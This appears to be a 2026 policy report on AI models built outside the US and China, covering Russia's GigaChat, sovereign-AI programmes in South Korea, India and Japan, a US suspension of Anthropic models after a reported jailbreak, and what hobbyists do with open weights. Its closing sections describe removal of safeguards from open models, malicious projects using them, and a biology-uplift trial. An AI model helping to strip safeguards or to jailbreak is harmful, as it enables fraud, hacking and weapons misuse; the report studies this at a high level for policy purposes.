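In its release notes, *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, Sber describes the 2025 models as trained from scratch, "without relying on foreign base weights". The design draws heavily on DeepSeek-V3, including its method of compressing the model's working memory and its 256 specialised "experts". But GigaChat 3.1 has 64 layers, according to immers.cloud's *GigaChat3.1-702B-A36B*, and DeepSeek-V3 has 61, so Sber can't simply have copied DeepSeek's weights and renamed them. For version 3.5 Sber also published the base model and intermediate checkpoints, which would let outside researchers trace how the model developed. Sber's claim of independence is plausible, but few people seem to have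 checked it, since its *GigaChat 3.5* page on Hugging Face showed eight downloads of those checkpoints in mid-July.

SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, an entry in a software catalogue, gives the size of the training data as 14 trillion tokens. If that is right, the training compute was

C ≈ 6 × (3.6 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3 a year earlier and slightly more than MBZUAI used for its largest K2 Horizon model. GigaChat 4 would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so it probably falls short too. Sber's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* reports that about 5.5 trillion tokens of the GigaChat 3 data were synthetic but doesn't name the models that generated them, some of which may have been Chinese.

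### How far behind China?

Sber published the most informative comparison in *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, where it tested its own model of that name against DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model from December 2025.

| Test (percent) | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Tasks in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
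| Using tools to serve customers (TAU2-bench) | 41.9 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| Factual questions in Russian (RubQ) | 76.1 | 81.0 | 78.3 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

The near-tie in the last row probably makes GigaChat look better than it is. At least six of the fifteen tests are in Russian, and without those six DeepSeek's lead grows from 0.9 points to 2.6. Sber also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode. DeepSeek reported a score of 73 percent on SWE-bench Verified with reasoning switched on, though with a different set-up.

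Even by Sber's figures, GigaChat was at least seven months behind Chinese open models in July, and those were about four months behind the best American ones. GigaChat probably lags further in hacking. Terminal-Bench is the closest of these tests to hacking because a model has to work through long computer tasks by itself, and GigaChat's score on it was less than half of DeepSeek's. GigaChat 4 may have closed some of the gap, but its headline scores also come from Sber.

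Independent test results are scarce. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) gives the model 0.361 out of 1 on a set of coding tasks in Russian, but an industry alliance that Sber helped found runs the benchmark. President Putin said in November that Russian developers could already compete abroad, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Путин отметил глобальное преимущество РФ в сфере искусственного интеллекта*. But foreign demand for the open models looks small so far. The main version of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra had about 1,300 downloads on Hugging Face in a month.

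### Yandex, T-Bank and borrowed bases

Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, was early to release an open-weight model. It trained YaLM 100B in 2022 on 800 Nvidia A100s (the generation before the H100) over 65 days. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes Sber's models as the first collection pre-trained from scratch for Russian, a claim that holds only if single models like YaLM 100B don't count.

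Yandex has since relied partly on a Chinese model. It trained YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, but said it had started training its larger closed model, YandexGPT 5 Pro, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

T-Bank, a large online bank, built T-pro 2.0 by training Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 40 billion more tokens, roughly one nine-hundredth of the 36 trillion Alibaba had used. The online marketplace Avito and the telecoms company MTS have adapted Qwen models in the same way. This is a sensible use of scarce chips, but if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, most Russian developers would be left with ageing base models, and Sber would be the main domestic source of new ones.

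### Chips and people

Sber trained GigaChat 3.5 entirely in FP8, a number format that uses eight bits instead of the usual sixteen. The Telegram announcement mentions custom code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Nvidia's A100 has no hardware for FP8, and the first Nvidia chips with it came out after Washington restricted chip exports to Russia in February 2022. Sber must therefore have obtained newer Nvidia chips through third countries or rented them abroad.

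Nobody outside Russia knows how many such chips the country has. The Russian machines on public lists date from 2021. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that one Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight H100s. The table assumes that every server was full and, as before, that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

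| Known computing | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sber's Christofari Neo (about 800 A100s) | 250 | 3 years | 320 years |
| Yandex's three clusters (about 3,800 A100s) | 1,200 | 8 months | 66 years |
| The Dell servers | 8,900 | 1 month | 9 years |

Russia surely has more computing power than the Dell shipment provided by now, though those servers may have gone to many buyers. But even ten times that shipment would take most of a year to complete one training run as large as today's largest. Sanctions have kept Russia far from the frontier, but it can still train models like GigaChat.

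They also seem to have made the work expensive. Experts consulted for Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) put the cost of developing GigaChat 4 at 4 to 6 billion roubles, or $50–75 million at 80 roubles to the dollar. At ordinary rental prices, the final training run for GigaChat 3 Ultra would have cost about $4 million. The figures aren't directly comparable, because development also includes staff, failed experiments and perhaps the purchase of machines, but buyers who must use intermediaries also pay more for each chip.

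Chinese chips are the obvious replacement, but Huawei struggles to meet demand in China, and Sber's use of Nvidia's CUDA software suggests that it hadn't switched by July.

Russia has also lost skilled workers. Its digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the IT workforce, had left that year and not returned, but that most still worked for Russian companies. Yandex's Dutch parent sold its Russian business in 2024 and kept some of the cloud and AI staff, who now work for Nebius, an AI computing company based in Amsterdam. Sber's progress since then suggests that enough engineers stayed to train a good model, but it is less clear whether enough stayed for several competing teams.

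### Iran, North Korea and Belarus

Iranian developers have published several Persian models, all small and mostly built on Western weights. The company Part AI adapted Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to make Dorna, and researchers at the University of Tehran adapted Llama 2 to make PersianMind. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform, with Sharif University among its developers. Iran's best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with a speed of 0.56 petaflops. Ten or twenty H100s could match it at the high-precision calculations it was built for. It is not publicly known how much of the country's computing survived the 2026 war with the United States.

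North Korea has no publicly known large model or AI cluster. Its universities publish some research on machine learning, and its operatives use foreign products. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at American companies. The country can raise money. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, roughly the cost of renting the computing power for a frontier training run. North Korea would have great trouble turning that money into 300,000 chips or the electricity to run them, but it doesn't need either to use a downloaded Chinese model for theft.

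Belarus shows the least sign of building its own AI models. It has had a respectable software industry, but many programmers left after the 2020 protests and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. No large Belarusian language model is widely known. For a US–China deal, Belarus is probably best treated as a user of Russian and Chinese models.

### Moscow's position on limits

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Putin said afterwards that they had discussed the opportunities and threats AI creates, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне*. Their declaration, as published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. Putin also said the leaders had not agreed to hold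 regular three-way meetings, according to the Russian magazine Expert's *Владимир Путин выступил на пресс-конференции по итогам трехстороннего саммита в Китае*.

A week later, at Sber's annual AI conference, Putin said that the APEC summit had discussed broad international cooperation in applying AI, the news agency Prime reported in *Путин рассказал, что на саммите АТЭС обсуждалось сотрудничество в области ИИ*. Such cooperation would give Russia more AI and does not involve limits, which Putin has long treated as futile. In 2023 he told the same conference that a ban was impossible, because others would go on developing AI and Russia would fall behind.

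In December 2024 Russia also voted against a UN General Assembly resolution to hold consultations on autonomous weapons, even though the resolution imposed no limits. It passed 166 to 3, with Belarus and North Korea also voting against.

Russia has looked for partners instead. In December 2024 Putin announced an AI alliance with developers' associations from other countries, including members of the BRICS group of emerging economies. A few weeks later he told his government and Sber to cooperate more closely with China on AI.

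### Why sanctions change the bargaining

Washington can threaten to stop selling chips to the Emirates, but it has already cut off Russia. More sanctions could make imports through third countries slower and more expensive, but Putin told APEC leaders that Western sanctions had failed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Xi and Putin meet in Shenzhen a day before Trump trilateral* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that Trump has recently rejected new sanctions, so the threat isn't very credible either.

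Washington still has sanctions relief to offer. It could unblock Sber or license some chips in return for a promise not to publish dangerous models. But the chips would make Russia better at building such models, and Ukraine and most of Europe would object to rewarding Moscow for any concession unrelated to the war.

Russia has its own reasons to refuse to join a US–China AI deal. It is fighting a war in which software is increasingly important, it has little cause to trust American inspectors, and an openly published model is one of the few advanced products it can still offer other countries.

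China could withhold more from Russia. It publishes the base models that most Russian developers adapt, it is the only plausible large supplier of non-American AI chips, and Russia's wider economy depends on trade with it. Some evidence suggests that such pressure can work. In December 2023, Washington threatened foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry, and large Chinese banks then refused or delayed many Russian payments. But the banks did so to protect their own access to dollars, not because Beijing had chosen to discipline Moscow. Xi and Putin met five times in 2026, and Xi would presumably want something substantial from Washington before risking those good relations to enforce an AI deal.

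He might do it to protect China if a Russian release made it easier to attack Chinese banks or power grids. He would have a stronger legal basis with North Korea, because a 2017 UN Security Council resolution, which China supported, already forbids all member states from supplying the country with electronics.

Chinese pressure would work best at restricting access to future chips and base models. It would do less to stop Sber, which already has enough computing power to train another GigaChat. If the deal limited training above a threshold near the frontier, Russia could hardly break the rule this decade without far more chips than it is known to have. If the deal limited releases instead, GigaChat 4's successor could become one of the strongest new open models in the world simply because Chinese developers had stopped releasing theirs. Sber publishes its weights on Hugging Face, which is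 based in New York, so Washington could order the site to remove them, but a Russian server could offer the same files the next day.

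## What are India, South Korea, Japan and other middle powers building?

South Korea, India and Japan all pay companies and universities to build language models, partly so that no foreign government can cut off their access to AI. The US gave them a stronger reason in June 2026, when it barred all foreigners, including allies, from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. South Korea has come closest to the frontier. India and Japan have spread their money over more projects. Some of the Japanese models are built on the weights of Chinese models, as are several Russian ones.

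### The June suspension

Anthropic received the order in a letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

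The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* relays reports that a Chinese group was behind the jailbreak. The government's evidence isn't public, so it is hard to say who was right.

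The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). To have them lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious use. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose them, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Foreigners waited longer for Mythos 5, the version with stronger hacking abilities. It returned first to selected American organisations, and Anthropic still had to agree with the government on access for foreign partners, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

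The US curbs on Anthropic's models probably did little practical damage. India is the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude models, but its companies had used Mythos for only a few weeks. Pankit Desai, who runs an Indian cybersecurity company, said that losing Fable 5 would hardly matter, but that losing Mythos 5 was a setback (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). Governments were more worried that Washington could impose such curbs again.

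South Korea reacted most concretely to the order, which was meant to keep hacking ability out of foreign hands but gave an ally a reason to develop its own. In July its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised a national cybersecurity model by the end of the year, made by training an existing Korean model on security data. He admitted that current Korean models weren't good enough for the job and said the country should consider building one as capable as Mythos, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year* (2026).

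An Indian official said New Delhi would raise the matter through diplomatic channels, and the government was already seeking a much larger budget for the next phase of its AI programme. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on a handful of AI tools, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and announced that 35 countries had signed an American declaration on AI, Axios reported.

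### South Korea's tournament

South Korea makes its developers compete for public support. Fifteen consortia applied in 2025 and the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The government subsidises their computing, data and researchers, evaluates them every six months and moves the losers' resources to the winners, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The judges also gave credit for open-source policies, according to the title of The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*.

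The South Korean government provided 768 Nvidia B200 chips per team in the first half of 2026 and promised each remaining team about 1,000 for the second half. Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정* puts the cost of renting 1,000 chips for six months at 40 billion won, or about $28 million at 1,450 won to the dollar. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a team with 1,000 chips would need about four months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 32 years to reach 10²⁷, roughly the size of today's largest training runs. SK Telecom and LG can add their own chips, but they would need a great many to train at that scale.

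The first evaluation, in January, eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI, and the start-up Motif Technologies later joined as a fourth team. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the full results of the second evaluation, in August.

| Team | Benchmarks (out of 40) | Experts (out of 35) | Users (out of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
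| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best benchmark results, because 60 of the 100 points came from experts and users, who judged models partly on how useful they would be to Korean industry. That may be a reasonable way to spend public money, but a government that only wanted to catch up with the frontier would choose differently.

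The ministry said the best Korean model had narrowed its gap with the world's best from 19 points on the Artificial Analysis index in January to 16 in August, according to 이 in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. The two figures may come from different versions of the index, and the August figure relies on Motif 3, whose team the government had just dropped.

Officials also have doubts. Nam's *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, who runs the president's AI council day to day, asked in August whether the project "remains viable". The government still plans to choose two winners in early 2027. But Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’* reported that the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, spoke of a consensus for reorganising the programme so that Korean developers can really compete with frontier companies.

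### What counts as built from scratch?

Digital Today reported that Naver Cloud passed the January benchmarks but failed the independence test because it had used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The weights were for a vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers a language model can process. Naver replied that the encoder wasn't the core of its model. Teams could borrow an open design, but the ministry required them at minimum to reset the weights and train them themselves.

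If a user in Seoul gives Naver's model a photograph of a street sign, an encoder that Alibaba trained in China converts the picture into numbers, and Naver's own language model uses those numbers to write an answer in Korean. Naver trains and runs its models mainly on chips that Nvidia designs in California and a Taiwanese company manufactures, though some of the memory inside them comes from South Korea. Naver can keep using its copy of the encoder, but to get a better one it must wait for Alibaba to release it or train its own on American-designed chips.

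The same rule protected Upstage when the head of a rival company claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Z.ai. Upstage showed its training records at a public session, and he apologised. By the Korean standard, the Emirates' K2 Horizon would also count as independent, even though its developers copied the dimensions of Alibaba's models.

### India's many small bets

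India approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees over five years, about $1.25 billion at the time. A little under half was for computing. Private data-centre companies have supplied the programme with about 38,000 chips, mostly from Nvidia. Start-ups and researchers rent them at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour.

The government invited proposals for Indian models in January 2025 and eventually chose 12 organisations, as Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models* notes. Sarvam AI, a company in Bangalore, got 4,096 H100s for six months. It had drawn some mockery in May 2025 for Sarvam-M, which it made by fine-tuning a French model, Mistral Small. In February 2026 it presented two models trained from scratch, and it later published both under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger, Sarvam 105B, uses about 10.3 billion of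 its 105 billion parameters for each token and saw 12 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (1.03 × 10¹⁰) × (1.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is less than a third of what K2 Horizon's largest model took. Sarvam's 4,096 chips could have done that much computing in five or six days at full speed, so most of the six months must have gone into experiments, other models, later training or getting the machines to work. A shortage of chips probably wasn't Sarvam's main constraint. The company compares its model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and similar mid-sized open models, but independent results are scarce.

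BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, got the largest grant, about 989 crore rupees, and aims to eventually train a trillion-parameter model. In February it presented a much smaller model, Param2, which has 17 billion parameters and is built to handle India's 22 official languages.

Since the suspension, Indians have argued about whether to go further. One proposal was for a fund of $5 billion a year (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*), about 20 times the mission's original yearly budget. Paras Chopra, founder of an Indian research laboratory, called building a model like Fable "a compute and funding game" (Financial Express, *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*). Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, thinks India would gain more from applying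 AI than from competing to build the largest models.

Sridhar Vembu, the founder of software company Zoho, also opposes spending tens of billions of public money on it. He wants the government to ensure that Indian organisations use smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026). That is the cheapest protection against another suspension, but it would be much less effective if Beijing agreed with Washington to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights.

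### Japan's GENIAC

Japan's economy ministry started GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, in February 2024. The program pays part of the computing bills of selected companies and universities, in rounds of about six months. The first round supported 10 projects with about 8.4 billion yen, the second 20 projects and the third 24. Each project chooses its own cloud provider and rents what it needs, so there is no standard number of chips per team, unlike in South Korea.

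GENIAC did not require developers to train models from scratch, and only some did. The National Institute of Informatics trained LLM-jp-3 172B from scratch on H100s rented from Google. It used about 2.1 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much compute as Sarvam's larger model. The start-up Preferred Networks also trained a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch. ABEJA, a Tokyo company, got good results in Japanese more cheaply by further training Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and kept "Qwen" in the new model's name.

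Rakuten, the online retailer, was less open about its model's origins. In March 2026 it released Rakuten AI 3.0, promoted as Japan's largest high-performance model, without naming a foreign model as its base. Users soon noticed that the configuration file identified the model as DeepSeek-V3. A configuration file describes a model's design, so it doesn't prove by itself that the weights came from DeepSeek. But the model is also the same size as DeepSeek-V3, and Rakuten has reported no training run large enough to produce such a model from scratch.

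| Model | Country | Release | Parameters (active) | Licence | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 172B | Japan | December 2024 | 172 billion | Developer's own | From scratch |
| ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese | Japan | 2025 | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B |
| Sarvam-M | India | May 2025 | 24 billion | Apache 2.0 | Mistral Small |
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | South Korea | Around January 2026 | 519 billion (33 billion) | Apache 2.0 | From scratch |
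| Sarvam 105B | India | February 2026 | 105 billion (10 billion) | Apache 2.0 | From scratch |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Japan | March 2026 | About 700 billion (40 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Apparently DeepSeek-V3 |

The Japanese government seems to have decided that it spreads these subsidies too thinly. In December 2025, Japanese media reported a plan to put about 1 trillion yen over five years into a new company involving SoftBank and Preferred Networks. The company would build a trillion-parameter model.

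### Canada, Singapore and Brazil

Canada has one serious developer, Cohere, which sells models to companies and governments. In December 2024 the federal government awarded Cohere up to 240 million Canadian dollars to buy computing capacity inside the country. The data centre belongs to CoreWeave, an American company subject to US law.

AI Singapore, a national programme, trained the first version of SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, from scratch. It then switched to building on American models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it added a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Singapore can change base models fairly easily, which protects it from a ban by the United States or China alone but not from a joint ban.

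In its 2024 AI plan, Brazil promised 23 billion reais over four years, including money for a supercomputer and models in Portuguese. The best-known Brazilian developer, Maritaca AI, started its Sabiá series from Meta's Llama, and no Brazilian model is close to the frontier.

### What "sovereign" means

Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's chief executive, defines sovereign AI as the ability of countries and companies to use and improve AI systems "within their own perimeters". A ministry that downloads a Chinese model and fine-tunes it on its own machines meets that definition. South Korea has a stricter standard, requiring its teams to train every weight themselves. Singapore prioritizes languages and data, while Canada has mainly paid for computing infrastructure within its borders.

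Middle powers that talk about building their own AI hardly ever mean using their own chips. The closest exception is Fugaku-LLM, a small model that Japanese researchers trained in 2024 on a supercomputer with processors designed by Fujitsu but made in a Taiwanese factory. South Korean companies design chips for running finished models. According to Segye Ilbo, Upstage earned credit in the August evaluation for working with one of these companies, FuriosaAI. Such chips would help keep a model running after an American embargo, but they wouldn't be suitable for training a new one.

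The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) argues that South Korea should instead use models from several countries and make itself indispensable to them, as the Netherlands has done with ASML's chipmaking machines. A state in that position would not need to match the most advanced models, because it could retaliate if someone cut off its access.

### Would they publish what the two powers withhold?

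A limit on the largest training runs would hardly affect these countries. Even if all 38,000 chips in India's programme were H100s, they would take about two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. These countries, especially South Korea, are more likely to undermine a limit on open releases. In August, South Korea's best model was at least two months behind the best open Chinese models, so if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs, Korean companies might be able to offer something comparable within a year.

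In September, Bae rejected the idea of slowing down AI development. He wrote in a post that adjusting pace is "an entirely different matter" for a leading country than for one that is catching up (The Korea Times, *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development*, 2026). But he was talking about development, and a country can train a model quickly without publishing it. He also said in the post that AI needs brakes that work, and promised a separate programme for frontier models (안, *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*, 2026). The planned cybersecurity model may be the first real test. If it proved good at attacking software, Seoul would have obvious reasons of its own to keep the weights private.

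The South Korean government could restrain its developers without a new law. It rents their chips for six months at a time and could refuse to renew the rental for a team that published a dangerous model. The United States has plenty of influence over South Korea, which relies on American troops for its defence. South Korea also depends on trade, and semiconductors make up about 40 percent of its exports, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* (2026), an editorial that calls for shared safety rules. China is one of the main buyers of them. If the United States and China both asked for the same restraint, South Korea would find it very hard to refuse.

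Japan would probably agree sooner. It too relies on the United States for its defence, and in 2025 it promised to invest $550 billion there to get lower tariffs. Its developers also have less to lose from a ban on their own releases, since several of them build on foreign weights, though they would suffer more if no new Chinese base models were released. Canada also has reasons to agree, since it sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States and Carney already wants international rules.

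Even so, the allies could fairly object that giving up publishing their own models would make them more dependent on American ones, which the US government has shown it can withdraw overnight. The June order treated allies exactly like America's adversaries. Japan and South Korea would be sensible to ask for guaranteed access in return, which Lutnick did not offer in his letter to Anthropic.

India is the hardest of the three to predict. It has no defence treaty with the United States and has refused for decades to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. A US–China agreement that let the two powers keep their best models and asked others not to publish theirs would look very similar from New Delhi. Deccan Herald argues that each foreign refusal to supply technology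 since India's 1974 nuclear test has pushed the country to develop its own.

Yet India has observed a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests since 1998 and broadly follows the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, though it has never been allowed to join. It might treat AI the same way, refusing to sign a deal but keeping any dangerous model to itself. It also needs American chips, and in February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, the US-led alliance for AI and chip supplies. For now India's choice matters little, because no Indian developer has a model that Washington or Beijing would want to withhold.

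## What can hobbyists and small groups do with released weights?

With a good gaming graphics card, one person can change how a small open model writes, what it specialises in and what it refuses to do, usually within a day. Making the model much more capable in general is far harder, and hobbyists depend on a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, for their starting models. The non-state actors Bessent spoke of in May would be hard to regulate one by one, because millions of people download these models. A US–China deal could affect future releases but could do little about copies people already have.

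### How many people adapt models

Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* by Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026). Many of the models are adaptations of other models, and Alibaba's Qwen is the most popular base. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives in a statement to Fortune (2026). The counts probably differ partly because they define derivatives differently. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives but more than 200,000 models tagged Qwen.

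A derivative can be a fine-tuned model or just a compressed copy. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 and found 18 direct descendants. Only five were fine-tuned, and the rest were compressed copies. Other people then built on two of the five, and the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Qwen was the base for 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1 percent in January 2024. Over the same period, the share built on European models fell from 58 to 4 percent. These figures exclude models with five downloads or fewer and copies that were only repackaged for home computers.

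Most of these models have few users. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that 85.6 percent of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and that about 44,000 models, 1.5 percent of the total, account for nearly all downloads.

Independent developers matter as distributors. Hugging Face says their share of downloads rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress and adapt the big companies' models for ordinary users. The download figures include image and speech models, and some of the "independent" developers are surely professionals.

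### What a fine-tune costs

Few hobbyists publish their costs, but these are easy to estimate. The cheapest common approach is to compress the original weights to about half a byte per parameter, leave them fixed, and train a small set of added parameters. The table assumes 10 million tokens of training data, perhaps 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, and the same H100 speed and $2 hourly rent as the earlier estimates.

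| Model | Memory for the weights | Smallest practical machine | H100-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical 8-billion-parameter model | 4 GB | Ordinary gaming card | 0.3 | Under $1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 GB | Gaming card with 24 GB | 1.1 | $2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36 GB | One H100 | 3 | $6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,400 GB | About 20 H100s | 4.3 | $9 |

A good gaming card is perhaps a sixth as fast as an H100, so the smallest model would take about two hours at home and Qwen3.8 27B most of a night. The rental prices are minimums because they leave out failed attempts and the time it takes to collect good examples, which is probably the biggest burden for most hobbyists.

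Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, needs the memory of 20 H100s, far more than hobbyists have at home. A small group with a modest budget could rent them for about $40 an hour in total, though making them work together takes some skill. Most people don't try to run a model that large, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads in Lambert and Brand's data.

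### What fine-tuning can and cannot add

Style is the easiest thing to change in a released model. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned to imitate ChatGPT's style, and human raters thought the results were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models hardly improved on tests of knowledge. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding examples.

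Hobbyists and small groups can also make a model more skilled in a particular field, especially if the base model already has most of the necessary knowledge. In early 2025, a team led by Stanford researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions, using about seven H100-hours. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 percent. On graduate-level science questions, which require more knowledge, it gained only about 8 points. The competition had 30 questions, so the mathematics result is rough, but the pattern fits the usual explanation that the examples taught the model to work through problems at length using mathematics it had already seen.

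Fine-tuning can make a small model as good as a much larger one at a narrow task, such as sorting documents or writing in one programming language, but it rarely makes a model much better at everything. A hobbyist who wants broad improvement normally waits for the next base model.

Users can also remove the safeguards that a developer has trained into an open model. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a report for the research company 10a Labs, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) found 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face. The original models were published between January 2024 and early March 2026. With related files, the total is about one in 200 models on the site. The count is uncertain because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study of criminal use, started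 from 17,104 models, but not all of them had lost their safeguards, since most were found through search terms such as "uncensored".

People published about 89 such originals a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, though the total is less certain than this increase. At least 1,055 accounts have produced them, but 61 percent published only one. A model that never refuses still has only the knowledge of its base model, so the danger depends mainly on how capable the base is.

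### What have non-state users gained?

Some people intend to misuse these models. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used models without safeguards, and an AI classifier labelled 411 of them as openly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or hacking. More than a third were general chatbots. The count doesn't show whether anyone used these projects successfully or whether they worked better than older criminal tools.

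The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They worked without teachers, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

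Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). Sixty-nine percent of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet-only group, and AI users got further through most of the individual steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

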